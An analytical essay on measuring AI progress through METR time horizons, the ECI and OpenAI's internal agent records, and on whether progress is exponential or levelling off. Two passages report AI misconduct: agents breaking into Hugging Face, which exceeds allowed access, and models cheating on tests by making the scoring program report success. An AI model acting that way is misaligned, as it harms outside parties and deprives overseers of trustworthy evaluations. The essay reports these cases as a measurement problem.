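In his essay *The Real World vs the Graphs* (21 November 2026), Naam estimates AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. From the companies' records, he gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. His test-based estimates, which use a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points, are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

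The gap is even larger for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, AI can by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam puts the overestimate at more than a hundredfold, though he credits the group with warning that real work might lag well behind benchmarks. The group has since revised its forecasts.

Naam got 16 minutes by raising the figure calculated directly from OpenAI's records, because some failures weren't the agent's fault. Researchers sometimes give it an ambiguous or impossible task, and its tools sometimes break. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent that succeeded at 72% of all tasks would have succeeded at 80% of the possible ones.

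OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough version of the calculation, assuming, as METR does, that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. In October the odds were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, for tasks of two to four hours and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, for tasks of four to eight hours, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, and raising the odds from 0.85 to 4 requires halving the length about 3.4 times. Starting from 170 minutes, the middle of the shorter range on a logarithmic scale, that gives an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes.

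| Length of task at which agents succeed | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out his adjustment. The 80% row is also very sensitive to small errors, since it extrapolates a long way from tasks at which agents mostly fail. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the result would have been 28 minutes, and if it had been 38%, about seven. A better score on long tasks lowers the result because it flattens the fitted curve. The 50% figure would have stayed near two hours in both cases. Naam had more data, since OpenAI charts other task lengths too, but his 16 minutes could easily be 10 or 30. An error of that size is far too small to explain a 33-fold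 gap.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On METR's tests, recent models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. That is 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes from OpenAI's records, so the gap at 50% is little more than half the gap Naam found at 80%.

Naam has good reason to prefer 80%, since few people would rely on a colleague who got half of everything wrong. Many jobs need far more than 80%. A pharmacist who filled 99% of prescriptions correctly would still make several serious mistakes a week. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that there are no data on how long a task AI can complete 95% or 99% of the time.

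### Whose time the tests measure

The simplest reply to Naam is that the two sets of figures are based on how long different people take. METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam says it estimated that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If a newcomer needs two and a half hours to fix a fault, the person who wrote the program might need 15 minutes. An agent that can fix it has a horizon of two and a half hours by METR's measure and 15 minutes by the other.

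Dividing by the full factor of ten would shrink Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four, and the gap at 50% success from 18 to less than two. On this reading, the tests measured ability fairly well, but people misread the results by treating a newcomer's hours as an expert's.

But the full factor of ten may not apply, because ten is the top of METR's range and OpenAI says only that its task lengths are estimates of the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for someone new to the code, both measures assume the same kind of worker and the whole 33-fold gap remains.

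Witkin gives another reason to think that METR's human times are too long. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew, and it paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more. METR also paid bonuses, which weakens this objection. Suppose the hourly rate is $100 and people take four hours on average. Somebody who succeeds in four hours earns $400 plus a bonus of $200. Somebody who succeeds in three hours and beats everyone else earns $300 plus bonuses of $600. People who expect to be the fastest therefore have a good reason to work quickly, but the rest still have a reason to take their time.

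### A delay or a different trend

If the tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice by a constant factor of 33, practical ability follows the same curve as the test results, only later. Thirty-three is about five doublings, since 2^5 is 32. At four months per doubling, agents at OpenAI would reach today's test-based estimate of nine hours in about 20 months, or around the middle of 2028. A 41-fold gap would take 21 months. Even Naam's hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, or a little over two years, as he acknowledges.

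Todd used METR's messiness scores to argue that AI will master messy work too, but later. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, so he expected it to catch up. Witkin took the low success rate on those same tasks as a reason to distrust METR's chart. Both are right about the results, but Todd's point matters more for a forecast because a low success rate that keeps rising at the usual rate doesn't stay low. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as doing new research, so the similar rate of improvement may not carry over to work outside the tests.

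Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. He reports that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The rough figures above fit this. According to iXBT, scores on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, they would have risen between nine and ten points in the seven months from March to October, enough to multiply a test-based horizon by 3.8. In real work, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. If the figures are right, agents have become much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones.

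If the gap widened, the argument from delay would fail, because nobody could use the test results to predict when practical ability will catch up. The table assumes that the test-based horizon keeps doubling every four months.

| Real-work horizon doubles every | Time to go from 16 minutes to nine hours | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months | 33-fold |
| 5 months | 25 months | 50-fold |
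| 8 months | 40 months | 93-fold |
| 19 months | 8 years | 170-fold |

The rough figures correspond to five months at 50% success and 19 months at 80%. At five months, Naam would be right that the gap is widening, but AI would still change research work within a few years. At 19 months, someone starting a doctorate now could finish it before agents could reliably do a day's work. If practical ability levelled off, the gap would keep growing as long as test scores improved.

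### Whether the gap is really widening

Seven months of data from one company can't settle this. Google has published figures for only one period, so nobody can calculate a trend from them.

The tasks in OpenAI's records also change. As agents improve, researchers trust them with harder work, which can hide the improvement. Suppose a researcher makes 80 routine requests and 20 hard ones, and the agent succeeds at 70% of the routine ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 58 successes. A better agent succeeds at 80% of routine requests and 25% of hard ones, but the researcher now gives it 40 routine requests and 60 hard ones. Its total falls to 47, although it is better at both kinds.

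Comparing tasks of the same length only partly removes this problem, because an hour of monitoring a training run is much easier for an agent than an hour of writing software to run models. The bias can also go the other way. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to give agents, perhaps because they have learned what agents are good at.

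OpenAI's security measures may have affected the figures too. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put significant new restrictions on the environment where it trains models, and in August it moved work with its most capable model to more secure systems. An agent that can't reach a website or install a program may fail at a task it could have done in June. These changes came in the middle of the period for which Naam reports slow growth.

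OpenAI could remove the effect of changing tasks by giving each new model the same sample of old requests. But it could use only requests that it can score and that still make sense months later without the researcher who made them. The sample would therefore be another benchmark, with much the same bias towards tidy tasks.

Naam's evidence that the gap is large is therefore much better than his evidence that it is widening. The gap appears at two companies and at two success rates, and only the most generous allowance for experts' speed nearly closes it. His evidence that the gap is widening comes from one company's records over a few months, during which both the tasks and the working conditions changed.

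### How unreliable agents can still be useful

OpenAI's researchers act as if their agents are useful for more than 16-minute jobs. TechRadar reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. According to iXBT, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, especially from people who build the product, but a willingness to give up 40% of a team suggests that the staff find the agents useful.

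An agent can save time even when it often fails, as long as checking its work is quick. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 45 minutes, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. At March's success rate of 23%, the average time is 45 minutes plus 77% of three hours, or about three hours and four minutes, slightly longer than without the agent. At October's 46%, it is about two hours and 22 minutes, or 21% less than without the agent.

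In general, an agent saves time once its success rate exceeds the share of the task's time that checking takes. In this example the threshold is 25%, so the agent went from slightly harmful to clearly useful in seven months. A moderate improvement near the threshold can quickly change what people do with AI, so usefulness may not rise slowly and steadily. Record test scores may change nothing if the agent's success rate is still far from the threshold.

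The calculation depends on the person catching every mistake. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a long time to correct. If checking a task takes as long as doing it, an agent saves no time, however good it is. This may be why agents have helped so much more with code, which a computer can test in seconds, than with legal advice.

### The speed of adoption

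The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even a reliable AI would change society slowly, because its effects depend on people and organisations changing how they work, which takes much longer than releasing a model. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans, for example, still has to test it on its own patients, decide who answers for mistakes, and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "AI as Normal Technology", but they don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

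Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope". Businesses take on new people all the time, and skilled immigrants start doing useful work almost at once without the economy being redesigned for them. He argues that AI as good as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and a manager who had tested one copy would know what the next would be like. He thinks companies aren't paying trillions of dollars a year for AI because it can't do what knowledge workers do.

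Patel's argument works best for AI that can do a whole job. An AI that does 60% of a job is harder to put to work than a person, because somebody has to divide up the tasks, check the AI's work and decide what the employee does with the rest of the day. The law may also require a licensed person to sign a prescription or a building plan, however good the AI is. So slow adoption explains the present, when AI does parts of jobs, better than it would explain a future in which AI could do whole jobs.

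Usage within OpenAI partly supports both views. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that its legal, finance and recruiting staff switched from a chatbot to its agent Codex for most of their AI work only around April 2026. Other departments had switched earlier. Most other organisations will probably take longer, since these staff work for the company that makes Codex. But once they started, they switched much faster than the earlier departments had, and the average lawyer or recruiter soon produced more than 85% of their AI output with Codex. Codex was improving during the same months, so either better technology or changing habits could explain the switch. The figures also measure how much the staff used Codex, not how much it helped them.

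The two explanations lead to different forecasts if AI levels off. If slow adoption is holding AI back, its effects will keep growing, as in Mowshowitz's "only internet big" outcome. If Patel is right and the models lack necessary abilities, AI's effects will stall soon after the models do.

Narayanan allows that a sudden break, such as recursive self-improvement, could make his framework wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research at Google, with people still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. In the same month, METR found a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

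## What the capability curves can and cannot show

METR concluded that Anthropic had sped up because a line through the company's test scores became steeper. Some people expect similar lines to flatten. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, but we can use simple algebra to calculate how far apart the two are at each stage, and so how accurate measurements must be to tell which one AI is on.

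### How far an S-curve falls below an exponential

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

ability at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate, and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)) is so much larger than 1 that the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost the same as *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). This is exponential growth, and it's the curve somebody would draw through the early data.

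Dividing the S-curve by this matching exponential gives 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀))), which equals 1 minus the share of the ceiling already reached. The S-curve is therefore 10% below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below it at the midpoint. Its growth rate is lower than the exponential's by the same percentages. The table applies this to a time horizon that at first doubled every four months.

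| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at the current pace | Time left until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | None |

If AI is on an S-curve and has reached a tenth of the ceiling, a model that would have had a ten-hour horizon on the exponential trend has a nine-hour one. METR can't measure long horizons nearly that precisely, and David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but Lee points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from five hours to 66. If the exponential trend had predicted 12 hours and AI had already reached the midpoint of an S-curve, the true horizon would have been six hours, which is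 still inside that interval. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

Using many models helps because some of the errors cancel out. But every model attempts the same tasks, so if METR has misjudged how long a task takes people, the mistake affects all of them. Estimates of the doubling time also differ. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original chart, while Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. The difference is about as large as the slowdown at a tenth of the ceiling, but in the direction of faster growth.

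Past data can still rule out a low ceiling. Suppose METR could measure well enough to rule out any shortfall above 20%. The horizon would then be at most a fifth of its ceiling, so if the horizon is 40 hours today, the ceiling would be at least 200 hours, or five working weeks. But a curve with a 200-hour ceiling would reach its midpoint in eight months, so even measurements far better than today's couldn't rule out a marked slowdown within a year.

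### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its results would have its midpoint far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. Scott Alexander uses this failed fit as a warning against calling a slowdown too early.

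Ge and colleagues draw the curve's ceiling in a chart without giving a number, but their other figures imply an upper limit. The curve's mean squared error is about 27 over 15 models. If horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors implies, the curve can't be more than about 20 minutes off for any one model. GPT-5 has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so the curve was at most at two hours and 37 minutes when GPT-5 came out. That was two months after the curve's midpoint, where it reaches half its ceiling, so the full ceiling must be below about five and a quarter hours.

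The two teams probably got such different midpoints partly because they measured error differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon, while METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for a model with a one-minute horizon and for another with a two-hour horizon. The errors are 12 seconds and 24 minutes, so the second counts 14,400 times as much when squared. On a logarithmic scale they count equally. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons rose in roughly a straight line.

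| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve looks by far the best here, but it is also the only one that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this error, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. They also had too few models to hold some back for checking the predictions.

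METR's evidence for an exponential trend was also weaker than it looked. METR reported an R² of 0.98, meaning the trend accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. That variation is enormous, because the models range from GPT-2 to systems that can do hours of work. If the horizons have a standard deviation of four doublings, a trend with an R² of 0.98 still typically misses a model's horizon by about 0.6 of a doubling, or roughly 50%. A shortfall of 10% or even 25% in the latest models would hardly lower the R².

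The two-part model in the table separates what a model can do without reasoning from what reasoning adds:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base ability × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants fitted to the data. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability reached its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and projected that reasoning ability would reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

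The product of two S-curves can look exponential for a long time. If base ability grows by 5% a month and the reasoning multiplier by 10%, the product grows by 15.5%. After base ability levels off, the product still grows by 10% a month until the reasoning multiplier levels off too. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves.

The proof doesn't quite describe what happened. The percentage growth of each S-curve only falls, so the percentage growth of their product can only fall too. But METR's time horizon started doubling faster after 2024, which means its percentage growth rose. The version fitted to the data can speed up because it adds reasoning partway through as a new factor.

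### What later models refuted

Ge and colleagues' preprint is dated 9 February 2026. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart shortly before that, on 4 February, and Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after, on 20 February. Lee reports that GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about six hours, half that of Opus 4.6.

These figures come from a larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from two hours and 17 minutes to about three hours. Raising the highest ceiling that the fit allows by the same proportion gives just under seven hours. Opus 4.6's estimate was above that, but the bottom of its confidence interval was not. Later models were clearly above it, with The Decoder reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. By November the best models had reached a working week, nearly six times the ceiling.

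The two-part model's forecast was closer but also too low. If GPT-5's three hours had doubled every seven months, the pace METR originally reported, the horizon would have been about nine hours in July 2026. Reasoning was then near its projected midpoint, so its contribution could at most double, which would put the ceiling at around 18 hours. This is a rough estimate, but a working week is more than twice as long.

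METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three-hour time horizon gives about 13 hours by November 2026, a third of what METR measured. Both curves had fitted the earlier data well but were too low within a year.

This partly vindicates Ge and colleagues, who wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They wrote that they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential improvement plausible. Their S-curve was wrong, but they were right that a curve fitted to 15 points deserves little trust.

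The later results also don't refute the idea that progress will stop if new breakthroughs stop. Pretraining picked up in 2026, and METR attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI itself. Ge and colleagues could treat either as a new factor with its own S-curve. But if they can add a factor whenever the horizon keeps rising, no result could count against the theory. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how high the horizon can go without one.

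### Testing curves on results they haven't seen

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to early results and see how well they predict later ones. Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 study of acceleration. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the errors in the curve's predictions, then added one more result and repeated this. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

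Epoch AI tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. It fitted them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For the first three, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

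A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best, so they showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change of pace.

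None of the eight curves Epoch AI considered levels off at a ceiling, so it didn't test whether an S-curve would predict better. It could have detected a slowdown that had already begun, because two of the curves consist of straight segments whose slope can fall. Its results are good evidence that progress sped up, but they give little evidence of how long the faster pace will last.

Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A six-month test is unlikely to identify one. For example, one forecaster might expect the ECI to rise by a steady 14 points a year, while another expects that pace to start at 14 points a year and increase by 20% every year. Their forecasts would differ by only a third of a point after six months, but by 44 points after five years, almost twice the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

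Results since April suggest that the pace has held or increased. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a rise of about 19 points a year, though that rate depends on which two models are compared. By iXBT's figures, OpenAI's internal version of the index has also risen slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year, but OpenAI uses different tests and its own models, which could easily explain such a small gap.

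### How METR calculates a time horizon

All these comparisons take the scores as given. METR bases its scores on how long tasks take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, the shortest of which take a person a second, and used these times to put them all on one scale.

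METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and sets the task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Leaving out failures can make a hard task look shorter than it is, since the people who would have needed longest may give up. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

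The model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × log₂(task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(*α*/*β*). With lengths in minutes, a model with an *α* of 6 and a *β* of 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of about 1.39, which this model has on tasks of about 24 minutes.

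METR leaves a model's release date out of this calculation and adds it only when drawing the chart, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. METR does assume that doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from 10 hours to 20.

A 99% horizon would be a better guide to which tasks people can hand over, but METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A few faulty tasks would also badly distort the result. If mistakes in the instructions make two of 100 tasks impossible, a model that completes all the others scores 98% and misses the 99% standard.

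No single time horizon describes AI's ability across all kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care METR had put into its tasks but thought human working time was a strange measure of their difficulty. People and machines often struggle with different things. A calculator instantly multiplies two ten-digit numbers, which takes a person several minutes by hand, while a toddler can pick up a toy that a robot drops.

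Statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have since tested this on METR's own data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI from these results, instead of assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Overall, the time a task takes humans was a good guide to its difficulty for AI, which answers much of Marcus's objection for tasks of this kind.

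Tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from two to 30 minutes, so a small improvement in this range can greatly extend a model's time horizon. Suppose each doubling in length adds one unit of difficulty, except between two and 32 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. That range contains four doublings, so a model that improves by 0.8 units goes from a two-minute horizon to a 32-minute one. The same improvement would take a model with a one-hour horizon only to about an hour and three-quarters.

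Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from three to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results left out of the fitting more accurately than METR's method did.

This flaw probably strengthens the evidence for acceleration. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose tenfold in 21 months, from four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. Most of that increase lies in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. The horizon then rose ninefold in about a year, to six hours with GPT-5.2, in a range where each doubling does add difficulty, so the second increase was harder to achieve even though it took less time. Nguyen and Fithian don't draw this conclusion, and they explicitly do not challenge the exponential trend.

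### How Epoch AI calculates the ECI

The ECI doesn't use human time at all. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and looks for the numbers that best explain all of them together. Each model gets an ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The formula has the same shape as METR's:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI can compare models that haven't all been tested on the same benchmarks. If models A and B were both tested on an old benchmark, and B and C were both tested on a new one, it can compare A with C through B. This lets it place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, even though a test that suits one would be useless for the other.

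The formula fixes only the relative positions of the models, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Percentage differences between scores are meaningless because they depend on this choice of scale. Fable 5.2's 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's 150, but different scores for the two reference models could have made the difference 2% or 200%.

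The distances depend on the shape of the formula's curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, and so does going from 95% to 98.1%. Nobody has shown that the second gain takes as much ability as the first. Other S-shaped formulas could fit many of the scores about as well. They would put the models in nearly the same order but give somewhat different distances between them.

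The choice of benchmarks can also affect the slope of the trend. Researchers write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tests that set the scale around 170 mostly didn't exist when the best models scored 130. If the newer tests include more of the tasks that developers train for, the index will rise faster than it would with a fixed mix of skills. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up in its study are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they measured different kinds of work.

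### Exponential and linear can mean the same progress

A series of earthquakes with magnitudes 5, 6 and 7 increases linearly in magnitude and exponentially in energy. Seismologists don't argue about which description is right, because energy is a physical quantity and they know how to convert between it and magnitude.

The ECI and the time horizon are related similarly. Naam's rule of thumb equates five ECI points with one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year correspond to a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. But AI has no counterpart to energy, since there is no known underlying quantity of ability that could show which of the two scales has equal steps.

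If every added hour of time horizon counted equally, the rise from six hours with GPT-5.2 to 12 with Opus 4.6 would oddly mean that AI gained as much ability in two months as in all the years before. Counting doublings seems more sensible, but it makes going from one second to two as large an improvement as going from 20 hours to 40, and it's hard to say why these should be equal. Nguyen and Fithian's result shows that doublings aren't equal for AI even within METR's own tasks.

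Whether AI has passed the midpoint of an S-curve also depends on the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues dated the midpoint of their curve to June 2025 on a scale of hours and minutes. The same curve plotted in doublings would have no midpoint, because it would be slowing from the beginning.

Claims of acceleration have the same problem. Progress of 14 points a year is faster than 6 a year only if a point near 150 represents more than 6/14, or about 43%, as much ability as a point near 120. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic depends on a similar assumption. The assumption is probably reasonable over short distances, since the ability each point represents would have to fall by almost half within a few years to explain the whole speed-up, but nobody can check it from the scores alone.

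The curves can show a plateau more reliably than a slowdown, as long as the tests behind them aren't saturated. If new models were no better than old ones, both the ECI and the time horizon would go flat, and so would any other scale that ranks the models in the same order.

People can judge what a change in pace means for a particular job by using a unit that is meaningful in that job. For example, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. That result doesn't apply to other companies, but a manager can understand the size of the gain without having to convert points into another unit.

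### When the tests run out

A curve can also be wrong because the test has too few hard tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed its error ranges for the best models. Within months, the larger set also had too few hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 were meant to take 16 hours or more. If a model can do two of those five, one more success moves its success rate on them from 40% to 60%, and so from below 50% to above it.

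Cheating makes a model's horizon harder to measure. A model can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for example by finding the scoring program and making it report a success. The Decoder writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tests more than any model before it. The article gives the model's horizon as either 11 hours or far above 16 hours, presumably depending on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated.

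It isn't clear how to score attempts in which a model cheats, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, does four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 57% if METR leaves those attempts out. METR uses software and staff to flag suspicious attempts, and several people review these before it settles the scores, but any cheating they miss would still raise the model's time horizon.

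The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added longer tasks in that update but will soon need still longer ones. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a horizon of one working week becomes about ten weeks in a year, and timing even one person on a task that long takes more than two months.

METR also added tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said that the models' weakness on open-ended work didn't surprise him. These first results don't show a trend, so METR will have to repeat the tests with later models before anyone can tell whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or only started at a lower level.

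The choice of tasks could therefore affect whether METR's chart shows a plateau. The measured horizon could stall while models keep improving if METR runs out of long tasks again. If METR adds only tasks that a program can score, the horizon could keep doubling even though AI makes little progress on other kinds of tasks.

### How soon a real plateau would show

Suppose the best models stopped improving at the level of Opus 4.6, and METR kept measuring new ones at about 12 hours, with a range of five to 66 hours. With a doubling every four months, the old trend would pass 66 hours after about ten months. Until then, a single new model could be on the trend and measure at 12 hours only because of noise. Several models in a row at 12 hours, or better long tasks, would settle the question sooner.

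The ECI would probably show sooner whether progress has leveled off. Its trend is 14 points a year, so six months without a higher score would leave the best model seven points below it. A gap of about three points, like the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, can be enough to tell two models apart with near certainty. But the index covers only released models, so it would also level off if companies withheld their best ones.

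A gradual slowdown would take longer to recognise. If the pace fell from 14 points a year to 10, the index would be two points below the old trend after six months and four points below after a year. A single strong release could hide a gap of that size. Fable 5.2, for example, beat the previous record by five points.

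## Why treating today's abilities as the ceiling leads to surprises

The curves can't show in advance whether AI is about to level off, so anyone planning a few years ahead has to guess. Many people guess without noticing, when they see that today's models do something badly and plan as though that will still be true when the plan ends.

### How a test result turns into a forecast

Suppose a teacher gives a chatbot the same essay on two days and gets a B and then a D. She correctly reports that the chatbot's marks are inconsistent. A colleague sums this up as "AI can't mark essays consistently", and a year later the school board relies on that sentence when it signs a five-year contract with human markers. Nobody made a forecast, but the contract makes sense only if AI stays bad at marking for most of the five years.

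This present-level assumption is easy to miss because the present tense can describe either a temporary state ("the kettle leaks") or a permanent fact ("oil floats on water"). Mowshowitz's list of arguments against transformational AI includes the claim that current AIs are stupid because they can't solve some simple problem. That argument uses evidence about current models to draw a conclusion about what AI will ever do to the world.

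Slow publication makes the problem worse. If the time horizon doubles every four months and researchers publish a test a year after running it, the best models can by then complete tasks eight times as long as the tested models could. By the time someone reads the study a year after publication, the best models can complete tasks 64 times as long.

People who study AI trends for a living can make the same mistake. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. On the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two admitted that he hadn't thought carefully about the bet's milestones. He had unintentionally bet on a large slowdown,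 since past trends already implied that they would lose "unless progress slows down by a lot".

### Four meanings of "AI can't"

The sentence about marking essays could mean four things, and each needs different evidence.

| What the speaker means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model can't do it | Repeated tests of that model, with a record of its version, instructions and tools |
| No system available today can do it | Tests of the best models, with the best instructions and tools anyone has found |
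| No system will do it by a stated date | A forecast, with reasons and a probability |
| No system will ever do it | A proof or a law of nature |

Even a claim about a single model takes more testing than people usually do. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

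A claim about the best system available can be wrong simply because nobody has tried very hard. In 2021 the best published score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 with extra training in mathematics. GPT-2 was two years old by then, and the researchers hadn't given a larger model the same training. So although the score measured that system accurately, it was a poor guide to what AI could do at the time.

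A dated claim is more useful because somebody can check it later, though its wording still has to be precise. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger grades the predictions she made in mid-January. Her forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. During the summer she decided that prediction had clearly failed too, but when she graded it, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

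Claims that no system will ever do something are occasionally justified. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and this applies to AI of any size. No number of failed tests could support a similar claim about marking essays, because people can mark essays and people are physical systems.

The school board needs to know what AI will be able to do over the next five years, but it has evidence about only one chatbot. Optimists also generalize from too little evidence, but they overestimate AI. When a company shows its model completing a task on stage, this proves only that the model can succeed once, and customers may still wait years for a product that does the task reliably.

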